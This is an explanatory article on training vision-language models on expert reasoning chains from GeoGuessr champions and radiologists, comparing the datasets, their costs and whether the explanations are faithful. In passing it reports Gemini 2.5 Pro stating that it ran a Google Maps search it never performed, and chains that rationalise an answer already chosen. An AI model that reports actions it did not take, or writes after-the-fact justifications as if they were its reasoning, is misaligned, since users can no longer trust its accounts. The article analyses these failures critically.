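# Training vision-language models on expert reasoning chains so that their predictions can be checked

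## What it means for a prediction to come with checkable evidence

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. VLMs can name the country in a street photograph or the disease in a chest X-ray. An answer alone is hard to use, because checking it means solving the problem again, which takes skill the user lacks. One remedy is to train the model on the reasoning of experts, such as radiologists or champion players of geography games, so that it also writes down what in the image supports its answer. If this works, a user who could not have found the answer can still check whether the evidence is in the image.

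### How a VLM writes an answer

A VLM processes both text and images as tokens. A text token is a word or a fragment of a word. For an image, the model usually cuts the picture into small regions and turns each into a list of numbers, which the network then processes much as it processes a word (Kayser, 2025, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*). The network uses the image tokens and the user's question to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a token that marks the end. It produces both "the poles are concrete" and "Ukraine" this way, and no step compares a finished sentence with the picture.

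Training adjusts the probabilities. For an image $I$ and a target text of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, Kayser gives the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, I)$$

Each term is a penalty for one token. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01.

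The loss formula is the same whether or not the model learns to explain itself; only the target text changes. An answer-only label contains the final answer without any reasoning, such as the single word "Ukraine". Any internal route from the pixels to that word lowers the loss, even a bad one. Kayser recalls a skin-lesion detector that relied on the ruler in the picture. A reasoning chain is a written sequence of observations and inferences that leads to an answer. With a chain as the target, the loss also rises when the model fails to predict "concrete", "white" or "roof", so training encourages it, to some extent, to register those details. But the loss rewards the model for writing what the person who wrote the chain would have written about such a picture, not for reporting how it reached its own answer. Most of the difficulties with explanations start from this gap.

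### One street in Ukraine

GeoGuessr is an online game where players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected expert chains (reasoning chains by people skilled at the task) from three top players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion. It also asked VLMs to explain their guesses on the same scenes. One scene is a roadside in Ukraine.

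Casapu's chain starts with the utility poles, which are square and made of concrete, a type most common in former Soviet countries such as Russia and Ukraine. The houses have white walls and grey sheet-metal roofs, a combination Casapu associates with the south of Ukraine, around Dnipro. There are no conifers or birches, which fits the warmer south. Casapu concludes that the place is certainly in Ukraine and probably near Dnipro.

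Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, also answered Ukraine. Its chain starts with the "overall aesthetic" of Eastern Europe, then lists a white house with a picket fence, Soviet-type concrete poles and a Soviet-era bus stop. It also describes faint Cyrillic script on the bus stop, gives the first six letters of Zolotonosha, a town in central Ukraine, and states that a Google Maps search confirms the exact location, down to the street. No such search took place, because the models in this experiment had no tools. Talreja and colleagues give the passage as an example of hallucination (a statement about something absent from the image) and of what they call false tool use.

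A benchmark that scores only the country gives both chains full marks. A reader with no special knowledge can also check the chains' statements against the photograph, though some statements are harder to check than others.

Most steps in Casapu's chain pair a visible detail with a claim about where in the world that detail occurs. The reader can easily check the detail in the image, by zooming in on a pole to see whether it is square, or by looking at the walls and roofs. Confirming that there are no conifers or birches takes a little longer, since the reader has to scan the whole frame and know what a birch looks like. Checking the geographic claim requires a source outside the picture, such as Street View scenes from neighbouring countries or one of the illustrated guides that players compile. This takes perhaps ten minutes for the poles. To check that such houses are typical of the Dnipro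 area, a non-expert would have to compare villages across half the country, and in practice will trust Casapu instead. Even a champion's chain is therefore only partly checkable, and its most fine-grained claim is the hardest to check.

Gemini's chain is more mixed. The fence and the bus stop are as easy to look for as the poles, but the "overall aesthetic" names no detail to look for. The two chains also disagree about the roofs, which Gemini's describes as corrugated asbestos or slate. They may be describing different houses, and the reader can check the photograph. The statement about the lettering is harder to check, because a reader who zooms in and finds only a blur can't confirm it, but also can't be quite sure that the model didn't extract more from the pixels than a human eye does. The photograph can't show whether the search took place, and a user of a chatbot that does have web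 access would need its activity log to find out. But the invented search includes a street name, and the best check is to open a map at that street and compare.

Checkable evidence is a statement about the image that a user can confirm or refute with less effort or skill than solving the task would take. Whether a statement qualifies depends on the user and on how it is worded. Talreja and colleagues told their experts to describe how a roadside post looks and where such posts occur, rather than write "this is an Austria bollard", because readers can verify a description more easily. They also wanted discriminative attributes, which are visible details that favour some answers over others.

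### Four properties of an explained answer

Someone who praises or distrusts an explained answer may have any of four properties in mind:

- the answer is correct;
- the stated evidence is in the image;
- the evidence supports the answer, in the sense of favouring it over its rivals;
- the evidence drove the answer, so that the model might have answered differently without it.

None of these guarantees another. In the Ukrainian scene, Gemini's answer is correct, but its most specific piece of evidence is a hallucination. On a Czech road, the same model called a white post with a tall orange reflector the definitive sign of Germany. The post is there, but more than one country has posts like it, so a user who checks only that the post exists will accept a wrong answer. Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, guessed Victoria, in Australia, citing a blue sky and white clouds. The scene was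 in Australia, but a sky like that doesn't make Australia more likely than any other country.

The fourth property is the hardest to see, and Kayser isolates it with a medical example. A model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and writes that an opacity in the right lower lung suggests it. If the opacity really is on the right but the model internally placed it on the left, the explanation is true but misreports the model. If the opacity is on the left and the model placed it on the right, the explanation is false but accurately reports where the model placed it.

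An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader that the evidence is present and supports the answer, whether or not this is true. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. Kayser uses a third term, correctness, for the factual accuracy of the explanation, and notes that other researchers have conflated it with faithfulness. The two are easy to confuse because a true explanation of a right answer looks like a report of how the model reached that answer.

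### Checkable without being faithful

A justification can be easy to check without being what produced the answer. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, a model with two modules. The first answers a question about an image. The second takes the image, the question and that answer, and produces a sentence of justification and an attention map, which shows which parts of the image the module weights most heavily. Asked whether the water in one image was calm, the model answered no, because there were waves and foam. Anyone can check that at a glance, but the sentence was generated after the answer and so cannot have produced it. When the first module was wrong, the second justified the mistake. For example, after the model misclassified an activity as vacuuming, its justification cited an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner.

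Measurements by Park and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the explaining module names the same details the answering module used. They asked people to outline the regions that justify each answer, and compared the outlines with each module's attention maps by rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On visual questions, the answering module scored 0.22 and the explaining module 0.34. On activity recognition, the scores were 0.01 and 0.39. Park and colleagues present the higher scores as a benefit of training on explanations, and they are one. But the gap also means that the explanations pointed where people would look while the answering module's attention weights lay largely elsewhere. Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what drives a network's output, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

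*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that writes its explanation before its answer rather than after. It writes the explanation from the image, and a separate step then predicts the answer from the explanation alone, so the image can affect the answer only through the text. In current VLMs that reason before answering, the answer tokens depend on the chain, as the formula above requires, but they also depend directly on the image $I$. A model can therefore settle on "Ukraine" from the pixels and write a chain that leads to it. Talreja and colleagues think this is common. In the low-scoring chains they examined, the text states a conclusion without enough support and the later steps rationalise it. They infer this from the wording, and testing it would require an intervention, such as altering the cited detail and checking whether the answer changes.

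For a single prediction, faithfulness perhaps matters less than one would think if the evidence checks out. If the poles and houses are as described, and that combination occurs only in Ukraine, then the photograph is from Ukraine, however the model reached its answer. Human experts may be no different. A player who recognises a country in a second can find the reasons afterwards, and those reasons still hold.

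This defence has two problems. First, a model that starts from its answer may select details that support it and omit one that counts against it, so its explanation can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. Second, checking the explanation for one image provides little evidence about the next. A VLM that relies on the presence of a ruler could accurately describe a lesion's irregular border, then fail on a lesion photographed without a ruler. Checkable evidence is therefore most useful when a person checks each case, and it is a poor substitute for faithfulness when deciding whether to trust a model unsupervised.

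### From crowd workers to experts

Before 2025, most human-written explanations for images came from teaching material or from crowd workers, who are paid for small online tasks. Park and colleagues had workers justify known answers in a sentence, which produced the dataset VQA-X. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), by Zellers and colleagues, introduced VCR, a set of questions about film scenes meant to test whether a model is right "for the right reasons". *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, counts VCR among the first image benchmarks to require a model to explain its answers. However, the model only has to pick the reason from four options. A language model that never saw the image picked correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best model that did see it and 93% for people, so much of the task was evidently to pick the reason that sounded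 plausible. Do and colleagues reused explanations that workers had written for pairs of sentences, and found only 57% of a sample relevant to the corresponding image. *e-ViL* (2021), by Kayser and colleagues, rebuilt that dataset with automatic filters, but Kayser still judged about a quarter of the resulting training explanations bad. *Learn to Explain* (2022), by Lu, Mishra and colleagues, instead took the explanations for its dataset, ScienceQA, from an online school-learning platform.

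| Dataset | Size | Source of the explanations | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X (2018) | 32,886 question–answer pairs | Crowd workers | One sentence, about 9 words |
| VCR (2018) | 290,000 questions on 110,000 film scenes | Crowd workers | A reason to pick from four options |
| e-SNLI-VE, rebuilt (2021) | About 430,000 image–sentence pairs | Crowd workers, mostly writing about text alone | One sentence, about 12 words |
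| ScienceQA (2022) | 21,208 school questions, 10,332 with an image | IXL Learning's teaching material | About 48 words, usually with a general lecture |

Most of these explanations concern things that almost anyone can work out. For example, Park and colleagues looked for questions that a person needs to be at least nine years old to answer. A user who can answer the question unaided saves no work by checking the evidence, so explanations are more interesting when their author knows more than the reader. In medicine, Kayser and colleagues had begun by 2022 to extract explanations from radiologists' routine reports. In geolocation, researchers gathered clues from player communities, Reddit comments and YouTube transcripts, or prompted VLMs to write synthetic reasoning chains. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 chains for 500 scenes directly from players. On these scenes, even VLMs that name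 the country about as well as the players do are worse at identifying the evidence.

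## Collecting reasoning chains from experts

Geography games collect millions of answers but almost no reasoning. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online game in which about 740,000 players have made 25 million guesses. Three people wrote reasoning chains for 500 of the locations. Because writing a chain takes minutes rather than a click, anyone who wants expert reasoning has to commission it or look for places where experts have already explained themselves.

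### What a collector has to decide

A collector can choose experts by rank, by qualification or by how well they did on the image in question. Talreja and colleagues chose by rank, using three players from GeoGuessr's Champion Division, the top 0.01%. *GeoExplain* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected Reddit comments and kept those whose posters had scored at least 4,000 of 5,000 points on the scene. This rule admits far more people, and it yielded 40,350 explanations from a little over three years of daily games. However, it also admits weak players who guessed well once, whatever reasons they gave.

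Experts can type their reasoning or say it aloud. Talking is usually faster, and radiologists already dictate their findings. In *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (2019), annotators described images aloud while moving the mouse over what they were describing. The software timestamped both the voice and the mouse, so each word was matched to a place in the image. But speech recognition made mistakes, so the annotators had to transcribe their own recordings afterwards. Writing gives experts time to look at the image again and to find words that help a non-expert locate the detail and check it.

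A chain can cover everything in view or only the discriminative attributes. GeoRC's experts included only the discriminative ones, which keeps a chain short enough to check but makes its omissions ambiguous. GeoRC co-author James Hays notes in *Geolocation*, a set of Georgia Tech lecture slides, that Casapu left road quality out of the Ukrainian chain because the other attributes were enough. A reader of the chain alone can't tell whether such an omission was deliberate. This matters more in a scan, because a doctor who writes nothing about a region may have found it normal or may never have looked at it. A checklist removes the ambiguity but adds many "normal" entries.

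Free text lets experts use any clue they find and describe it in their own words. On one South African road, all three GeoRC players picked out the wooden electricity pole. Casapu described a crossbar with many small insulators clustered on it, and said it is found especially in the Cape provinces. Tejas Santanam described two bars, with white insulators "that look like birds". Joshua Diao called the design unique to South Africa, whereas the other two wrote only that it occurs there. A person can see that all three are describing the same thing, but a program may not, and only Diao's description would be enough to identify the country. Fixed stages make chains easier to compare, but they suit tasks where a profession has already agreed on what to look for, and no such list exists for all the world's roads.

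A bounding box, a rectangle around part of the image, shows the reader where to look. This would help most with small details, such as the distant snow poles that one GeoRC player used to place a scene in the Nordic countries. But boxes take time to draw, and some evidence can't be boxed, such as the absence of conifers in the Ukrainian scene. GeoRC has no boxes, which Talreja and colleagues list among its limitations.

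Perhaps the hardest choice is whether to tell the expert the answer. Experts who don't know it have to work from the image and can state real uncertainty, but they sometimes write a persuasive chain that leads to a wrong answer. Telling them the answer ensures that their chains reach it, even when the image doesn't contain enough evidence to support it. For example, someone who knows that a photograph comes from Slovakia can usually find something Slovak about it.

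### GeoRC: free text from three champions

Talreja and colleagues took 500 scenes from 100 GeoGuessr challenges, using popular maps that sample coordinates at random and use the nearest Street View image. Casapu, Diao and Santanam each wrote a reasoning chain for the same 150 scenes and divided the other 350 among themselves, which makes 450 + 350 = 800 chains.

Under the written instructions, expert players should record their actual thought process, in any order and at any length. Each step pairs a description with a region, as in the bollard example. A player who recognises a Paraná pine, for example, should mention the features that set it apart from the other plants in the picture. Players may include weak evidence if they mark it as weak. A road in poor condition helps only slightly, whereas concrete roads together with single-insulator poles imply the Philippines. Players should also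 mention when an attribute can't narrow the location further, as with Thai architecture, which varies too little across the country to indicate a region. In the conclusion, players should state how sure they are and how wide their guess is, which may be a city, a group of countries or any tropical island.

One of Casapu's chains in the Georgia Tech slides follows this pattern closely. A car has a black number plate with white text, as in Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. Chevrons on a bend are black on yellow, as in Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries. A sign in English and Arabic makes Malaysia more likely than Indonesia or Singapore. The scene also has round concrete poles without a top piece, which are more common in Malaysia than in Indonesia, and coconut palms, which suggest the coast. Casapu concludes that the scene is certainly in Malaysia and probably in a coastal region such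 as Perak.

If $R_i$ is the set of places where the $i$-th attribute occurs, the answer should lie in

$$R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n,$$

the places that all $n$ attributes have in common. This is a simplification, since a step like "more common in Malaysia" only shifts the odds. Hays observes that one can shuffle the steps of such a chain without breaking it, unlike the steps of a mathematical proof. That holds for the Malaysian example but not for every chain, because the instructions let a step assume that earlier ones have already narrowed the region. Dark red-orange soil indicates Western Australia only to a reader who already knows that the scene is in Australia. Anyone who checks or scores steps one at a time will find some that are misleading on their own.

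Talreja and colleagues don't state that the players wrote without knowing the location, but the results imply it. Diao named the right country for 96.67% of scenes, Santanam for 90% and Casapu for 97.33%. If these figures refer to the 150 shared scenes, as the decimals suggest, the players made 5, 15 and 4 mistakes respectively. The benchmark's total of 800 means that no chains were discarded, so it presumably contains at least 24 fluent expert chains that conclude with the wrong country.

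Some of the experts' evidence was not in the images that the VLMs received. The players occasionally used the game's compass or tried to match the scene to a map. One chain for an Argentine scene concludes that, given the angles of the ridge and the road, a particular provincial route in San Luis fits well. GeoRC is a benchmark, not a training set, but a model trained on sentences like this would learn to report map comparisons it had not made, much as Gemini reported a search it had not run. Other clues are in the image but exist only in Street View. Casapu placed one scene in a US island territory partly because the truck bed of the camera vehicle was visible, a clue that would be missing from a holiday photograph.

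The three players co-authored the paper. Talreja and colleagues don't report the players' hours or pay, so the cost of a GeoRC chain is unknown.

### S-Chain: fixed stages from three doctors

*S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of brain MRI slices from people with and without dementia, which experts annotated by consensus. Every reasoning chain has the same four stages: boxes around the relevant regions, a description of what is abnormal there, grades on standard scales, and a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia.

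The scans come from OASIS, a public collection of three-dimensional brain images. Three doctors from three institutions annotated them independently, in this order:

1. For each brain region of interest, they chose the four or five slices that showed it most clearly.
2. They drew boxes around areas that Alzheimer's disease commonly affects, such as the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus.
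3. They wrote a short note on each box, such as "hippocampal shrinkage" or "sulcal widening" (wider grooves in the brain's surface).
4. They graded what they saw on three existing scales, separately for the left and right hemispheres.

The Scheltens scale grades the medial temporal lobe from 0 to 4. A grade of 2, for example, means that the cleft beside the hippocampus is moderately widened, the neighbouring fluid-filled space is slightly enlarged, and the hippocampus is somewhat smaller. The Pasquier scale covers shrinkage of the whole cortex, and the Koedam scale covers shrinkage towards the back of the brain. These definitions make a grade easier to check than a free description, at least for a reader who can locate the hippocampus on a scan.

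Le-Duc and colleagues kept an annotation only if at least two of the three doctors agreed on it. They report 100% agreement among the labels they kept, but the rule guarantees this, so the figure doesn't show how often the doctors disagreed. The excluded cases would also have been the natural ones for teaching a model to express doubt.

The step from grades to diagnosis is the hardest to check. Le-Duc and colleagues' own guidelines describe the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as primarily clinical, with cognitive tests and imaging in support. The threshold for an abnormal Scheltens score also depends on the patient. In one study they quote, the threshold at age 75 is 2 for women with little education and 2.5 for men and highly educated women. None of this information is in the slice, so a reader could confirm every box and grade without proving the diagnosis.

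The cases are also less varied than the number of chains suggests. The dataset's 12,325 slices come from only 64 patients, about 190 each, and neighbouring slices of one brain look much alike.

### What S-Chain cost

Le-Duc and colleagues put the total at about 2,100 hours of expert labour, or 10.5 minutes for each of the 12,000 images. Fifteen linguists spent 1,500 of those hours, about 100 each, correcting machine translations of the questions and answers. Each language has some 48,000 question–answer pairs, so 100 hours allows 7.5 seconds a pair, and the correction can't have been very thorough. The doctors spent the other 600 hours, or three minutes per image.

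Even the three minutes are doubtful, because Le-Duc and colleagues also estimate that a physician needs about five minutes per slice. For one doctor, that gives

$$12{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 60{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 1{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

and for three doctors who each annotate every slice, as the protocol seems to require, 3,000 hours. If three doctors shared 600 hours, each had one minute per slice to draw the boxes, write the notes and assign the grades. The 600 hours are an extrapolation in any case. Someone planning a similar collection would do better to budget five minutes per doctor per image, and therefore fifteen minutes of medical time for each image on which three doctors vote.

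### Chains that experts had already made public

Many experts explain their reasoning to an audience for free. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAVIG*, used YouTube videos by five popular GeoGuessr players, who talk while they work out each guess. In one video, the player zi8gzag uses discriminative reasoning before the game reveals the answer. The player infers Asia from single yellow road lines and the language on the signs, narrows the choice to Japan and Korea because of large spikes on top of concrete poles, and rules out Japan because of black-and-yellow guardrails.

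To turn such videos into training data, Zhang and colleagues used software that detected the result page at the end of each round, split the transcript there, and downloaded the same Street View scene in four directions. This produced 2,637 images. They then removed games in which the player could move around, since the player would have seen things that the image doesn't show. They also removed rounds with a time limit under 30 seconds, transcripts under 100 words and poor guesses, which left 1,120 images.

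Because the speech was informal and noisy, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite it. The model received the image, the transcript and the true location. Its prompt asked it to begin "without revealing that you know the exact location" and to make sure that the apparent guessing agreed with the known country. The finished chains are therefore partly synthetic. One example, from Ashkelon in Israel, cites palm trees, flat roofs and neatly paved roads with occasional dust, all of which would fit much of the Mediterranean. The player may have been equally vague, or the rewriting may have lost better clues. (Zhang and colleagues give the average length as 842 words, but their printed examples have roughly 100, so the figure probably counts characters.)

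Filtering by game score is less strict than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues give the score for a guess $d$ kilometres away as

$$5000 \times e^{-d/1492.7}.$$

Their minimum of 3,400 points allows an error of about 575 km. By the same formula, the 4,000 points that Cheng and colleagues require allow about 333 km. In Europe, many guesses in the wrong country fall within either distance. The GPT-4o prompt would turn a transcript that favoured the wrong country into a chain that arrives at the right one.

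One drawback of Reddit comments is that players post them after the game, when they know their scores. Cheng and colleagues removed famous landmarks, non-English comments, and explanations such as living nearby. The remaining explanations average 203 characters, with about seven per location. One of them places a scene in Mexico because candidates are running for "presidente municipal", the sun is in the south and the cityscape fits. It also compares the scene with an earlier one that isn't in the image and mentions that the poster never found Valle de Santiago on the map, so a model trained to reproduce it would learn to write about games it hadn't played.

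The three "gaming enthusiasts" who wrote chains for Song and colleagues started from the known locations and worked together, so each scene has one agreed chain and any disagreement is hidden. Talreja and colleagues object that some of these chains contain cosmetic remarks that don't help distinguish one location from another, which they attribute to the lack of a fixed protocol.

| Collection | Whose reasoning | Chains | Did they know the location? |
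|---|---|---|---|
| Talreja and colleagues | Three champions | 800 for 500 scenes | Apparently not |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five YouTube players, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1,120 | The players did not; GPT-4o did |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reddit posters with high scores | 40,350 for 5,459 places | Yes, after the game |
| Song and colleagues | Three enthusiasts, jointly | 500 | Yes |

In medicine, the closest counterparts to the YouTube players are pathologists who teach online. For *Quilt-1M*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2023) automatically converted 1,087 hours of pathology videos into 802,144 image-text pairs, about one for every five seconds of video. The texts average 22.76 words, too few to hold much of an argument, according to *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025), which describes a model trained on them. Many of the images are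 also poor. *Effortless Vision-Language Model Specialization in Histopathology without Annotation* (2025) reports that a later clean-up of the full collection, which also draws on tweets and research articles, kept only 232,039 of 1,017,708 pairs after removing low-quality images and those showing a narrator or overlaid text.

Researchers can also record pathologists at work and ask for an explanation only at the end. A digitised tissue slide is so large that the pathologist has to pan and zoom through it. For *PathStream* (2026), five pathologists examined 1,791 slides in a viewer that logged the visible area ten times a second. They gave their findings and diagnosis after each slide, and a sixth pathologist verified the diagnosis. This takes little extra time. In *Visual attention analysis of pathologists examining whole slide images of Prostate cancer* (2022), 13 pathologists spent an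 average of 103 seconds on a slide. At that pace, 1,791 slides would take about 51 hours, plus the time to state the findings. However, the log only shows where the pathologist looked, so someone still has to supply the reasons.

### Recognising first and explaining afterwards

Asking experts for their reasoning assumes that they know what it was. The Georgia Tech slides attribute much of a GeoGuessr champion's skill to "vibes", recognition that comes from experience and is too fast to really be detective work. Pathologists can also recognise some things quickly. According to *Generating dermatopathology reports from gigapixel whole slide images with HistoGPT*, an experienced pathologist can diagnose some cases of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, in seconds but takes longer to dictate or type the findings. Psychologists have debated such self-reports at least since 1977, when Richard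 Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little access to the causes of their own judgements and offer plausible ones instead. If this applies to GeoGuessr champions, they may be unable to follow the instruction to write down their actual thought process.

Hays accepts that the chains may be deductions made before the decision or justifications made after it, but says that "either way, they are accurate and useful". This seems right for a reader who wants to check a prediction or learn the game, but "accurate" is a little generous, because some of the chains lead to the wrong country and the experts' geographic claims don't always match. For example, Diao treats the South African pole as unique to South Africa, while Casapu and Santanam make a weaker claim, so either Diao overstated how distinctive the pole is or they understated it.

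Justifications written after the fact can also leave out the cues the expert used. Suppose a player recognised a scene from some mixture of light, road texture and camera quality, then wrote about the poles. A model trained on that chain could not learn from it how the player recognised the scene. This may be tolerable, because the best VLMs are weaker at giving evidence than at recognising scenes, and an expert can write down evidence even after the fact.

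A collector can't observe what drove an expert's judgement, but can test whether the recorded evidence is enough for someone else to reach the right answer. *Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026) describes such a test for slide viewing. Pathologists who saw only the sequence of images from a colleague's recorded session reached a mean accuracy of 89.7%, so the colleague had usually looked at enough to support a diagnosis. A written chain could be tested similarly by giving a second player the listed attributes without the photograph and counting how often that player names the right country. Eye tracking can also refute a stated reason. A pathologist who never looked at a tumour, as happened once in *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), can't have based the diagnosis on it. Looking at the tumour wouldn't confirm that it was the reason, though, because people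 also look at things that don't influence them.

The YouTube players explain their guesses before they see the result, so seeing the correct answer can't influence their explanations. But a player who recognizes the country at first glance and then talks to viewers for a minute is justifying a decision already made.

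## Extending a small expert set with machine-written chains

A few hundred expert chains can teach a model how to word an explanation, but not how each piece of evidence looks in an image. A common set of labels for chest X-rays has 14 classes, some of them rare. A hundred cases may include only one or two fractures, and a model can memorise those without learning to recognise others. Recording more cases is slow. For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), radiologists explained X-rays aloud, producing 7 to 12 minutes of audio per case. At that rate, 100,000 cases would take 11,700 to 20,000 hours to record.

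Developers have language models write most of the chains. A model can rewrite existing reports in the experts' style, extract the observations in a report that are relevant to a question, or write a justification for a question's known answer. All three methods produce synthetic chains, but rewriting and extraction start from what a doctor observed.

### Radiologists thinking aloud

Myronenko and colleagues recorded radiologists thinking aloud for NV-Reason-CXR, a small VLM from NVIDIA. A radiologist opens an X-ray on a web platform and records one thought at a time. OpenAI's Whisper model transcribes the speech. Whisper often gets medical terms wrong, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3, corrects the text and translates it if the radiologist spoke Turkish or Vietnamese. The radiologist then edits the record, or deletes it and records it again. Each record has one to five sentences, usually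 about one idea or region. A full case has 10 to 20 records, or one to two pages of text.

The guidelines suggest that radiologists start with image quality and medical devices, move on to the airways, lungs and heart, and finish with the bones and a summary. They also ask radiologists to voice guesses and doubts, which hospital reports usually leave out. In the sample that Myronenko and colleagues print, the radiologist sees wires in the breastbone and infers earlier heart surgery. The radiologist also says that the heart looks enlarged and that fluid around it may contribute to this, which an X-ray can't easily confirm.

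Radiologists could also draw a box around the region they were discussing, and the platform logged their mouse pointer. Myronenko and colleagues left both for future work.

By September 2025 the expert set contained 100 recorded cases, about half of them from radiologists in the United States. These served mainly as prompt examples for GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model used them to rewrite reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,827 chest X-ray studies, in the same style. It rewrote about 100,000 reports, or 1,000 for each recorded case. The chains that NV-Reason-CXR learned from therefore took their descriptions of how disease looks from the MIMIC-CXR reports, and their order, tone and practice of expressing doubt from the recordings.

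### One report and its rewrite

Myronenko and colleagues print one source report beside its rewrite. The patient has a chest tube, which drains air or fluid from around the lung. The report's findings take up five sentences:

- a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on the right;
- a chest tube at the base of the right lung;
- a small pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) on the right, with an opacity that could be atelectasis, or partly collapsed lung;
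- an enlarged heart;
- a clear left side, as far as it is visible.

The rewrite has eleven paragraphs.

| Rewrite, in order | Source report |
|---|---|
| Frontal view of acceptable quality, lungs well visible | Frontal and side views; nothing on quality |
| Chest tube at the right base, suggesting an earlier procedure | Same tube; the procedure is a safe inference |
| Trachea and both main bronchi open | Nothing |
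| Right upper lobe relatively normal | Nothing |
| Small pneumothorax in the right lower lobe | Small pneumothorax on the right, no lobe given |
| Right effusion and opacity, perhaps due to the pneumothorax or an infection | Same effusion and opacity, no cause given |
| Left lung clear, no fluid on the left | Visible part of the left side clear |
| Heart enlarged, which could mean cardiomegaly | Heart enlarged |
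| Hila (the roots of the lungs) unremarkable | Nothing |
| Upper abdomen partly visible, no free air | Nothing |
| Collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs normal | Nothing |
| Summary of the main findings; possible need for monitoring and intervention | Same findings, no advice |

GPT-OSS-120B processes only text, so it had no image from which to determine whether the trachea was open or the ribs were intact. It still commented on them because the prompt required it to go through every region and note both the presence and the absence of abnormalities. Its description of the right upper lobe closely follows the sample recording, in which a radiologist describes a different patient.

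Placing the pneumothorax in the lower lobe is a more serious problem. The air lies outside the lung, and in an upright patient it usually collects at the top of the chest. The position of the tube may have suggested the lower lobe. A precise location normally makes a finding easier to check, but this one could lead the reader to look in the wrong place.

Some of the apparent reasoning also adds nothing, such as the step between "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly", which mean the same thing. The prompt tells the model not to mention side views. Small effusions are often easier to see from the side, so a rewrite may attribute to the frontal image a finding that only the side view showed.

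GPT-OSS-120B then converted the rewrites into structured reports like those a hospital would file. This patient's structured report lists the bones and soft tissues as normal, although neither the original report nor the rewrite mentions soft tissues. The model also wrote about 500,000 follow-up questions and answers from the synthetic data, and these could repeat invented findings.

### What a model learns from findings nobody recorded

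Suppose that 4% of X-rays show a rib fracture and that reports mention half of these. If the rewriter adds "ribs normal" whenever a report doesn't mention a fracture, that phrase appears in the chains for 98% of images, including half of those with a fracture. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these proportions. A model that could recognise every fracture would therefore learn to give "normal" a probability of 50% when it saw one. A model that couldn't recognise fractures would learn to give "normal" a probability of 98% on every image.

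Most of the resulting sentences would be true, since most people's ribs are intact. But a reader takes "no fracture" to mean that someone checked, as it does when a radiologist says it while going over the bones. A model can reproduce the sentence without having learned to check.

Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the longer text can introduce noise, such as mild speculation, and expect the variety and volume of the data to make up for it. This is plausible for random errors, such as placing a pneumothorax in one lobe in one chain and in another lobe in the next, but less so if the rewriter always describes regions the report doesn't mention as normal, because more data only reinforces that mistake. The rewriter could instead skip those regions, but then the model would no longer learn the complete, systematic search that the radiologists demonstrated.

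Some false associations have causes other than the rewriting. In one case, NV-Reason-CXR reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. Myronenko and colleagues suspect that the two often occurred together in the training data. Since drains are a standard treatment for pneumothorax, the model would have learned this association even from accurate reports.

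### Extracting reasoning from reports

A radiology report usually moves from findings to an overall impression, so it already contains some reasoning. *ChestX-Reasoner* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract this reasoning. Given a question, its answer and the report, GPT-4o first listed what a reader would need to examine, then looked up each item in the report and joined the results into a chain. This produced 59,000 chains for training and 1,000 for testing.

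When the report doesn't mention an item, GPT-4o records it as normal. Fan and colleagues justify this by assuming that physicians report all abnormal findings. The assumption is more reasonable for a collapsed lung than for an old rib fracture unrelated to the patient's visit.

The extracted chains can also put a conclusion before its evidence. In one, the heart appears mildly enlarged, "suggesting that the cardiothoracic ratio likely exceeds" 0.50. A radiologist would instead use this ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, to decide whether the heart is enlarged. A reader can still check the claim by measuring the two widths.

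To filter the chains, Fan and colleagues compute a factuality score,

$$F = \frac{|O_{\text{chain}} \cap O_{\text{report}}|}{|O_{\text{chain}}|},$$

where $O_{\text{chain}}$ and $O_{\text{report}}$ are the sets of observations in the chain and in the report. They keep only chains with a score of 1. Before filtering, the average was 0.82. However, an observation that is missing from the report still counts as correct if it means "normal" or "no disease". The filter can therefore catch an invented tumour but not an invented healthy rib.

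It also doesn't test whether the observations support the answer. Fan and colleagues print a chain for an X-ray whose correct answer lists an enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs), an enlarged heart, lung opacity, fluid in the lungs and a support device. The chain describes the mediastinum, heart and lungs as normal and fluid as unlikely, and lists only the device, a catheter, as present. It still ends with the option that includes all five. The label apparently conflicted with the report, and GPT-4o combined them without resolving the conflict.

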